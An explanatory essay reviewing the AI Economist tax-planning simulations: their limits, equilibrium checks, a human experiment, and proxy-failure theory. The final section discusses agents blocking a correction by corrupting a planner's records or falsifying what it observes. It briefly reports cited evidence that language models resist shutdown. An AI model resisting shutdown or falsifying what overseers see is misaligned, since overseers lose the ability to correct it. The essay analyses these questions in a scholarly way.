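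Fixed weights keep the workers' basic abilities constant while the planner learns, until someone replaces the model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) studies a regulator that chooses market rules for people who let AI models bargain for them. A new model can change which rule the regulator prefers before anyone uses the model, because its availability changes what each side could threaten to do. A planner that has fitted its taxes to one generation of models might have to start again with the next.

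## How far can the simulated results be trusted?

Zheng and colleagues' claim that their framework escapes the Lucas critique holds only for behaviour that the agents can relearn. The agents' goals, skills and possible actions stay as the simulation's designers set them.

### What the agents can't relearn

In the four-agent economy, the strongest builder gets 22.2 coins for a house and the second weakest gets 13.3, whatever the tax rates. Real people decide whether to learn a trade partly by what it will pay after tax. If the second-weakest builder could train to match the strongest, it would earn 8.9 coins more per house, or 178 more over 20 houses. Ignoring transfers, it would keep 142 of those coins at a marginal rate of 20 per cent and 53 at 70 per cent. Training that cost the equivalent of 100 coins would be worthwhile only at the lower rate. The simulated agents can't make this choice,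 so the AI Economist's planner can tax skilled work heavily without ever causing a shortage of skilled workers.

Limiting agents to a list of 50 actions has a similar effect. A high earner in a real economy might emigrate, set up a company or hide income. Agents cannot learn to do any of these, because training only changes the probabilities of the actions on the list. The planner searches for tax rates with high scores, and a rate will score too well if the simulation leaves out its main drawback.

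Rawat calls the AI Economist's results "suggestive rather than decisive" partly because the welfare ranking of the tax systems depends on the simulation leaving out some responses.

Zheng and colleagues tied the simulation loosely to real data by adjusting skills, labour costs and the agents' utility function until incomes under the federal schedule roughly matched the American distribution in 2018. However, a match under one tax system is weak evidence of behaviour under another. In the earlier flat-tax example, a worker who adjusts to the tax does 0.8 units of labour at a rate of 20 per cent, and a worker who always does 0.8 units would produce the same data at that rate. At 50 per cent, the first worker yields revenue of 0.25 and the second 0.40. Telling them apart requires data from at least two tax rates.

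As a possible remedy, Zheng and colleagues suggest that future work could base the agents on records of human behaviour. This could bring the original problem back, since an agent that imitates people under current taxes may keep behaving the same way when taxes change. Rawat also cites a 2025 survey in which Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models built by imitation aren't robust against people who expect to be modelled.

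### A different score can change the ranking

Rawat's other reservation is that the ranking depends on the social welfare function. The 2020 results show how much. Equality times productivity gives its two factors the same weight, so the learned schedule's 47 per cent gain in equality over no tax easily outweighed its 11 per cent loss of productivity. A more general score is

$$\text{equality}^{a} \times \text{productivity}$$

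where a smaller $a$ means less concern for equality. The learned schedule beats no tax only if $1.47^{a} \times 0.89$ exceeds 1, which requires $a$ to be above about 0.30. Someone who cared less about equality than that would prefer the untaxed economy to this schedule, although a planner trained on their score would presumably have chosen lower rates.

The choice of objective also affected the tax schedules the planner learned, at least in the larger economy. With four agents on the Open-Quadrant map, the two objectives led to similar schedules. With ten agents the schedules differed, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity.

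### How to check for a best response

The agents may not be doing the best they can, even within the simulation's own rules. In the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues ended training once the planner and agents behaved stably. Rawat observes that "convergence" in this literature generally means only that training has stopped changing behaviour, without proof that the result is an equilibrium.

An agent's behavior can become stable well short of its best response, as when an agent has learned to do nothing. Training makes small changes to what an agent already does, so the agent can settle on a routine that works better than every similar routine but worse than a very different one. The entropy bonus also keeps agents slightly away from their best response, because it rewards them for acting at random.

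A direct check is to freeze the planner and all the other agents, retrain one agent by itself and measure how much its utility rises. In the notation used earlier, the largest possible gain for agent $i$ is

$$\varepsilon_i = \max_{\pi_i'} \; U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}, \pi_p) - U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}, \pi_p)$$

If $\varepsilon_i$ is zero for every agent, no agent can gain if it alone changes its behaviour, so the agents are in equilibrium under the planner's rule.

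In the flat-tax example, a worker that does 0.8 units of labour at a tax rate of 40 per cent has a utility of 0.16. Its best response is 0.6 units, which gives a utility of 0.18, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. If retraining only reduces its labour to 0.65 units, the measured gain is about 0.019. An idle worker could gain 0.18, but if it never tries working during retraining, the measured gain is zero.

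Retraining can miss an improvement, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain, apart from sampling noise. Rawat describes such figures as upper bounds, which seems to be a mistake. A small measured gain is good evidence of a small true gain only if the retraining explored widely enough to find a better routine.

Zheng and colleagues report no such check in the main text of the journal paper. Their best evidence is that the results matched the known solution in the simplified economy where each agent chooses its hours once. In that economy, an agent's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. In Gather-Trade-Build, it depends on prices, other agents' movements and taxes in later years, so the match is only limited evidence that the Gather-Trade-Build results are reliable.

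### What a larger study found

Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) did run such a check in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, on the economy of 100 worker-consumers and 10 firms mentioned earlier. Each simulation step represents three months. The worker-consumers choose an employer, their hours and what to buy, while firms set prices and wages. A government sets one tax rate on wages and another on profits.

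Curry and colleagues froze two of the three groups, retrained the third and compared its gain with the improvement it had made in the original training. They reported three gains, which were under 3, 10 and 1 per cent of that improvement. They concluded that the economy had reached an approximate equilibrium, but noted that retraining is not guaranteed to find the best response.

The check applies to whole groups, however, and a change that would benefit any one member acting alone may not benefit the group if everyone makes it. In the earlier bunching example, any one of four identical agents could gain 30 coins by earning two years' income in one, but none gained if all four did so. Retraining all four together would show an average gain of zero and miss the loophole. The check can also show a gain when no individual has a reason to change. Ten firms might all profit from raising prices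 together, even though none would want to do it alone. To detect tax gaming, researchers would have to retrain agents one at a time.

An economy can also have several equilibria. When Curry and colleagues let firms export, training reached qualitatively different outcomes. In one setting, firms raised prices and cut wages soon after they began to learn, at consumers' expense. Passing the check shows that an outcome can sustain itself, but a real economy might settle on a different one.

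The AI Economist's runs with different random seeds ended with similar tax schedules, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the seed. But every run began with the same tax-free phase and followed the same curriculum. Rawat notes that neither this study nor several comparable ones tested whether the results depend on how training starts. One test would be to train the agents first under a high flat tax instead of no tax.

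*Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024) criticizes earlier studies, including Curry and colleagues', for not examining how the training scheme affects whether agents reach an equilibrium. It describes a method that checks for equilibrium during training. The program repeatedly trains an approximate best response to a mixture of the strategies found so far, then adds it to the collection. Zheng and colleagues consider such methods hard to apply to an economy as complex as Gather-Trade-Build. A single check after training would take much less computation, since the four-agent economy would need only four retrainings per run.

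### Four agents and one network

The small population weakens the effect of taxes on work. Each agent gets back an equal share of all the tax collected, including its own. With $N$ agents and a marginal rate of $\tau$, an agent therefore loses only $\tau(1 - 1/N)$ of each extra coin it earns. A rate of 60 per cent discourages work only as much as a rate of 45 per cent with no tax returned when there are four agents, and 54 per cent when there are ten. Among millions of taxpayers, it would have almost its full effect. A planner that learned its rates in the four-agent economy would tend to set them too high for a large population, even if everything else were the same.

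One agent can also change market prices, as the strongest builder does when a tax leads it to buy less wood and stone. A single builder in a large economy would have almost no effect on prices, though a tax on all strong builders could still change them. The learned schedule's lead over the Saez formula was smaller with ten agents than with four, but two population sizes are too few to show a trend.

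The shared network is another limitation, because two agents in the same situation choose with the same probabilities. Real taxpayers with the same income differ in how well they understand the tax and how much they care about money. Also, if the network handles an unusual tax schedule badly, every agent in that situation makes the same mistake, and the planner may come to rely on that mistake.

### An experiment with people

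The 2020 preprint includes a test with human participants, which the main text of the journal paper leaves out. Zheng and colleagues recruited American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played in groups of four, each controlling a character on the same map the agents had used. Each group played four five-minute episodes in random order, one each under the learned schedule, the Saez rates, the federal schedule and no tax. Participants received 5 dollars plus a bonus of up to 10 dollars based on the utility they achieved. They earned an average of 11.26 dollars for about half an hour.

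People react more slowly than programs and found the trading interfaces hard to use, so Zheng and colleagues changed the economy.

| | Trained agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Open market | None |
| Actions that cost labour | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only |
| Labour cost of a house | Standard | 50% higher |
| Length of a tax year | 100 steps | 300 steps, or 30 seconds |
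| Income brackets | Standard | A third as high |
| Learned tax rates | Planner can reset them every year | Fixed |

Zheng and colleagues lowered the brackets because people produced less than the agents and would rarely have reached the higher ones otherwise. The schedule, nicknamed "Camelback", had high rates on incomes that corresponded to 39 to 160 coins in the original economy. They chose it from several that had done well with trained agents, after finding that schedules from more random planners transferred less well. Where they report this finding, they don't say whether it came from trials with people. If it did, the learned schedule had the advantage of being chosen partly on evidence from people, which the other tax systems lacked.

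In the first of the experiment's two batches, new groups formed after each episode, and in the second, groups stayed together for all four episodes. Zheng and colleagues excluded any episode in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins in total, because some participants had lost their connection or hadn't moved.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes played | 57 | 68 |
| Episodes excluded | 6 | 8 |
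| Measure reported | Equality times productivity | Inverse-income-weighted utility |
| Learned schedule significantly better than | No tax | All three alternatives |

The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez rates on equality times productivity, whereas with trained agents it had led by 16 per cent. The lead may have disappeared, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it, since the first batch had only about 13 usable episodes for each tax system and productivity varied widely. The learned schedule won more clearly in the second batch, but on a measure that the 2020 planner hadn't been trained to maximise.

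The statistics are also stronger in the second batch. For the first, Zheng and colleagues ran their test on individual participants, although everyone in an episode shares the same welfare score. This counts four copies of one result as separate observations, which exaggerates the evidence. For the second batch, they avoided this problem by comparing whole groups.

The rule for excluding episodes could have affected both batches. The experiment was partly meant to measure productivity, so if a tax discouraged people from working, its worst episodes might have fallen below 1,000 coins and been excluded. A breakdown of the 14 excluded episodes by tax system would show whether this matters.

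### What the people could not show

Removing trade took away the feature that Zheng and colleagues think is the main reason the learned schedule beats the Saez formula, so the experiment couldn't test that explanation. It shows that a schedule from one economy can do reasonably well with human players in a somewhat different one, which is an encouraging but more modest result.

The screen also showed participants how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax year. Zheng and colleagues found that this reduced the variation between trials. But working out how much to produce under a given tax is a large part of what the agents had to learn, and the program did this for the human participants. Taxpayers without such help might have responded less to the tax rates, or responded to the wrong ones.

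Above all, the experiment didn't test co-adaptation. The tax rates stayed fixed while people played, so the planner neither learned from them nor adjusted the rates to their incomes. Participants had five minutes with each schedule, divided into ten tax years of 30 seconds, which left little time to discover a loophole. The hint about profitable houses also directed their attention to the current year. Zheng and colleagues suggest experiments with changing taxes for future research.

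People found one strategy that the trained agents hadn't used. They blocked each other's way to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners. Characters and houses block movement in both versions, so the agents could have done this too, but training didn't produce the behaviour. This is a different problem from an action missing from the simulation.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the blocking partly to the lack of trade. An agent that can sell wood to its neighbours loses customers if it shuts them in, while a player who can't trade has less to lose. Moving also required no labour from people, so neither did blocking. They also suspect that people find it intuitive to keep resources to themselves. Training agents in the version without trade would help separate these explanations. If those agents also blocked each other, the changed rules would probably explain the behaviour.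 If they didn't, the simulation would be missing something about how people behave.

### Extensions and the warning against real use

Two studies described earlier reused Gather-Trade-Build, with mixed results for the original claims. Joint training did not beat the federal schedule in Yang and colleagues' short runs. In Gasztowtt and colleagues' test, the planner did just as well without observing the economy. This casts doubt on how much the planner gains from reacting to the economy, but not on the average tax rates it learned. Neither result is a test of the reported gain over the Saez formula.

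*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) extends the economy to trade in houses and building skills, and compares reinforcement learning with generative agents. Its appendix describes how strong builders learn to buy materials while weaker ones gather and sell them, but this restates the original finding rather than independently confirming it. Trade in skills is relevant to the Lucas critique because it loosens one of the original's fixed assumptions. A useful next step would be to train a tax planner with and without skill trading and compare the tax schedules. If they differed greatly, that would mean the original rates depend heavily on the short list of actions.

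In 2020, Zheng and colleagues declined to endorse the learned schedule for the real economy, and in the journal paper they describe their results as a first step that isn't ready to become policy. They also warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and present the outcome as an AI system's finding. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which applies the AI Economist framework to a simulated pandemic, calls the work a proof of concept and advises against using its learned policies for actual policymaking.

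## Is correction in these simulations a problem solved once or a continuing process?

The AI Economist's agents have the same 50 actions throughout training, so every way of avoiding tax was already possible when its planner began to learn. This limits what the simulation can show about the common view that nobody can fix the rules of an adaptive system once and leave them, because the people under the rules will keep finding ways around them. Whether the results support this view depends on what counts as a correction.

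### Three kinds of correction

During training, the program updates the planner's network after every round of experience, about 667,000 times over a billion steps. Each update slightly changes the planner's rule for setting taxes.

A trained planner can change the tax rates every year without its network changing, just as a thermostat turns the heating on and off while its setting stays the same. The planner's rule is fixed, and it is reliable only in situations similar to those in training.

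Retraining is a way to correct the planner when agents find something new after it has finished learning. Someone has to notice the change, add it to the simulation and let the planner and the agents learn again.

| Correction | What changes | What prompts it | Present in the AI Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training update | The planner's rule | A new round of experience | Yes |
| Yearly rate change | This year's tax rates | What the planner observes | Yes |
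| Retraining | The rule, after training has ended | A new option for agents, or a changed economy | No |

The experiments don't fully separate the training updates from the yearly rate changes. Zheng and colleagues took their welfare figures from the final 500 rounds of training, when the planner was still learning a little. The yearly changes may also matter less than they seem to, since Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the planner did just as well when it observed nothing useful. Some of these changes may be chance, because the planner draws each rate at random from the probabilities its network gives.

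### Evidence that training settles

The best evidence that correction can settle is that separate runs end with nearly the same schedules. Zheng and colleagues compared the learned schedules from every pair of runs across 12 settings (six economies, each with two objectives). The median distance was 0.15 for pairs from the same setting and 0.57 for pairs from different settings. A random pair from the same setting is closer than a random pair from different settings about 98 per cent of the time.

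They also report a p-value below $10^{-200}$ for the difference, which overstates the evidence because the 3,160 pairs aren't independent observations. The pairs come from only 80 runs, and each run appears in 79 of them. But the gap is so wide that a test accounting for this dependence would very probably reach the same conclusion.

It is less clear that the schedules had stopped changing. Runs that follow similar paths and stop after the same number of steps will look alike even if all are still changing, and the planner did keep raising some rates after the first 250 million steps. Averages can also hide changes, since a planner that alternates between rates of 20 and 60 per cent has the same average as one that always charges 40. If the compared schedules are averages over many tax years, as they are elsewhere in the paper, they could agree closely while the planner and agents kept adapting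 to each other within each run.

A tax schedule can settle and still leave a loophole open, as happened when the planner tolerated tax gaming. The planner and the agents have settled when neither has a reason to change, whether or not an outsider would consider the problem corrected.

### How a new option reopens the problem

The flat-tax example shows what the AI Economist leaves out. The planner has learned that a rate of 50 per cent raises the most revenue, 0.25. If an adviser then offers to route the worker's pay through an untaxed company for a fee of 30 per cent, the worker accepts whenever the tax rate is above 30 per cent, so revenue at the old rate falls to zero. After retraining, the planner's best rate is 30 per cent (if the worker pays the tax when the two cost the same), and it collects 0.21. Competition between advisers may then lower the fee.

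| Adviser's fee | Revenue at the previous rate | Best new rate | Revenue after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | – | 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 0.09 |

Each row has a definite answer, and a planner could find it and stop. Correction continues only because the fee keeps changing, and a planner that can only set the tax rate loses revenue with each change. If it could also tax the company, it could return to 50 per cent and collect 0.25 again, until someone devised another shelter.

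Yearly rate changes might not help here. Revenue never vanished at a 50 per cent rate during training, so the planner's network has had no chance to learn how to respond to that.

Correction is therefore most likely to settle when the agents' options and circumstances stay the same and the rule-maker can counter each option. It also helps if the rule-maker waits for agents to adapt before judging a rule. The learned price threshold in Brero and colleagues' marketplace met these conditions, but it would have failed if the sellers' costs had risen. A fixed set of options isn't enough by itself, since schemes and audits in the audit simulation kept cycling when every audit had to leave one suspicious event unwatched.

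### Taxable income as a proxy

A broader theory predicts that such problems will recur wherever someone rewards a measurable stand-in for a goal. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call the stand-in a proxy and its tendency to diverge from the goal "proxy failure". In one of their examples, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats in 1902 by paying residents for rat tails. People cut off the tails and seem to have let the rats go on breeding, and some bred rats for their tails. When the payments ended, the breeders released their rats, and the population surged.

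John and colleagues describe a regulator that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy for it. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that they can change the proxy without serving the goal. They argue that regulators can rarely do without proxies, because regulators have to rank their options without being able to observe everything they care about or predict every consequence.

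In the tax case, the nearest thing to a proxy is an agent's income in a single year, which stands in for what it can earn. Working less changes both yearly income and total earnings, but moving a house sale from December to January changes only the yearly figures, so it is the kind of independent path the theory requires. The theory fits only loosely, because agents in most of its examples try to raise the proxy, whereas a taxpayer shifts it between years.

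According to John and colleagues, a proxy's failure stays limited when the regulator is also under pressure. For example, a company whose sales targets reward the wrong behaviour may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to repair the targets. Training puts similar pressure on the AI Economist's planner. If gaming lowers social welfare enough, the planner's reward falls and its rates change.

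They also report a recurring result from economic models, that a regulator should reward a proxy less strongly when agents can distort it. For a tax, this would mean narrowing the gaps between bracket rates so that timing matters less. The AI Economist's planner did the opposite late in training, widening the drop in rates at 160 coins. That may have been the better choice if the loophole encourages strong builders to work, so the general result doesn't automatically apply to taxes.

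### The proxy treadmill

When agents find a way round a proxy, the regulator may change it, which gives them a new proxy to get round. McCoy and Haig (2020) named this cycle the proxy treadmill. In their example from early pregnancy, the mother's body relied on a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable, and embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it. Over several rounds, mothers came to require more of the hormone and embryos to produce enormous amounts of it, in forms that last longer in the blood.

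John and colleagues list three signs of a treadmill: an unstable arrangement, escalating amounts, and increasingly elaborate signals. Tax law seems to show the third when legislators close one tax shelter and promoters sell a variant.

The AI Economist could show hardly any of this beyond instability. Social welfare swung early in training, and the swings then died down. But the planner can't add a bracket, redefine income or start auditing, and the agents can't invent a transaction. Because the simulation's rules keep either side from becoming more elaborate, the stability at the end of training is weak evidence against a treadmill in real taxation.

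The theory allows for both outcomes. Some proxies inflate and then stabilize, as school grades have, and others are so closely tied to the goal that agents can't fake them. John and colleagues question whether models that solve only for an equilibrium can capture proxy failure, since such models assume an unchanging world in which the failure has already gone as far as it will. The AI Economist's main results have this limitation because they are averages from the end of training in an economy whose rules never change.

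### Replies to the theory

The journal published 20 short replies to the article. One discusses the relative sophistication of regulator and agent, using the example of a salesperson who can game her commission. She earns 10 per cent on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15 per cent on the second and 20 per cent on the rest. If she sells 4 million dollars' worth in a year, she earns 400,000 dollars by spreading the sales evenly across the quarters and 650,000 dollars by closing them all in one. Commission rates that rise with sales reward bunching, just as tax rates that fall with income do.

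A flat commission would stop this, but she could then get sales counted early or take over a colleague's clients. The reply's general point is that an employer hires an agent because the agent is better at the task, so the agent can usually get around whatever measure the employer chooses. The agent may have this advantage because it sees more or because it thinks and acts faster.

The tax agents have some of each. They know their own skill, which the planner doesn't, and their shared network gets ten updates for each of the planner's. However, their advantage runs out because the planner sees everyone's incomes and the agents, unlike the salesperson who went beyond her sales calendar, can't go beyond their 50 actions. The reply suggests that regulators hire former agents who know the tricks. For a tax planner, the equivalent might be a separate program that searches a proposed schedule for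 loopholes, as Fratrič and colleagues' program searched real tax law.

Another reply treats proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems under changing or uncertain conditions. A controller ordinarily uses a signal to adjust a target, but in proxy failure the target also adjusts itself in response to the controller. There are then two controllers, and which one is failing depends on whose aim is used to judge. The strongest builder succeeds by its own measure when it bunches its income. Calling this gaming a failure requires a wider standard, such as social welfare, and it may not have been a failure by that standard either.

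The AI Economist's planner resembles an adaptive controller in engineering, which typically has a fixed set of settings and varies their values as conditions change. The planner's settings are its seven tax rates. A new tax shelter may call for a setting that the planner doesn't have, and neither more training nor yearly changes to the rates will add it.

*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024) proposes a diverse and changing pool of agents as a remedy. The AI Economist has little such diversity. Its agents differ in skill and starting location, but they share a neural network and a utility function.

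Diversity among agents could reduce tax gaming or increase it. If only some high earners cared about timing, yearly income would remain a fair guide to what most people can earn, and the planner would lose less revenue. But a more varied population would also try more strategies, and might find loopholes that four copies of one network would miss. Diversity seems most promising as a remedy where a loophole depends on agents acting alike, as collusion between sellers often does, whereas an agent can bunch its income without anyone else's help.

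In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) take the commentators' replies as confirmation that the many cases share one mechanism, but their agreement does not test that claim. The theory would be more useful for tax design if it could predict which loopholes lead to repeated rounds of correction and which ones a planner can close for good or tolerate.

### The planner's score is also a proxy

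The planner also optimises a proxy, equality times productivity, which counts coins but leaves out labour, although labour matters to every agent. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising a score that omits something of value is harmful. It starts from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). If the valued features compete for limited resources, and the score rises with each feature it includes, then maximising the score eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

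One of Neth's examples has two features, which we can treat here as coins $x$ and rest $y$, neither below zero. Resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and true welfare is $x + y$. An optimiser that maximises only coins ends with about 4.25 coins and no rest, for a welfare of 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if the economy started with 3 of each, but a slight rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each. The harm therefore depends on the starting point, and Neth shows that the optimiser will leave welfare below its starting level if losing all of some omitted feature would be worse than the present state.

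This danger is smaller for the tax planner because the agents choose how much they work, and labour lowers their utility. In the flat-tax example, the untaxed worker does 1 unit of work and has a utility of 0.5. A planner rewarded only for output would gain from paying a 50 per cent bonus on earnings and recovering the money through a fixed charge. The worker would then do 1.5 units, and its utility would fall to 0.375. The AI Economist's planner can't do this because its tax rates can't go below zero.

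With four agents, the learned schedules were nearly the same whether or not the objective counted labour, but with ten, the planner whose objective left out labour chose lower rates overall. One would expect this from an objective that places no value on the rest people gain when they work less, but the two objectives also weight rich and poor agents differently, which could explain the result as well.

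Neth considers several remedies and finds problems with all of them. The most modest is to stop optimising once true welfare starts to fall, build a better proxy and begin again. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, but it requires only a sense of whether true welfare is rising or falling. It would make correction a continuing process even if the agents never found a new loophole, because the designers would still be correcting the proxy. That would be easy in Gather-Trade-Build, where the simulator records everyone's labour, but a government would need separate evidence about how hard people work.

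### The price of trial and error

The AI Economist learns by making a very large number of mistakes. The billion steps of taxed training contain ten million tax years if a step is one time step of the economy, or 2.5 million if each action by one of the four agents counts as a step. The planner began to improve welfare after about 300,000 tax years, whereas a government that revised its rates every year would make 100 trials in a century.

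The simulated failures hurt nobody. In the flat-tax example, raising the rate from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the worker's utility from 0.125 to 0.005, and in a real economy people would have to live through that year. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons to use simulation: opportunities for real experiments are limited, and such experiments raise ethical questions.

Simulation makes it easy to retrain the planner, but discovering new responses still takes trial and error in the real economy. The program can search only among the responses its designers have included, so taxpayers are likely to find a new shelter before the planner does. In the example with the adviser, the planner could soon learn that 30 per cent is now the best rate once someone adds the adviser to the simulation. Each year until then, the government collects nothing instead of 0.21.

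### Adjusting to a correction or preventing it

An agent can respond to a correction by changing its own behaviour or by trying to prevent the correction. The tax-gaming results show only the first response. The agents shift their income to suit the existing tax schedule, and the planner remains free to change the rates. The ratchet effect, in which agents hold back income to influence the planner's decision, would be closer to the second, but the experiments don't show it.

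An agent's goals can give it reason to prevent correction. Suppose the planner is about to raise the worker's tax rate from 40 to 50 per cent. Even if the worker adjusts its labour as well as it can, its utility will fall from 0.18 to 0.125. It would gain by blocking the increase, perhaps by lobbying or by corrupting the planner's records, as long as doing so reduced its utility by less than 0.055. The same utility function that leads agents to game the tax would lead them to do this if they could. In the AI Economist they can't, because none of their 50 actions conceals income or interferes with the planner's learning.

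When agents only adjust their behavior, the planner still gets accurate information about the effects of its taxes and can keep correcting them for as long as the agents keep adjusting. But if agents can block changes or falsify what the planner observes, a mistake that benefits them may become permanent. Neth notes that stopping an AI system when its proxy starts to fail assumes that the system will let itself be switched off. He cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.
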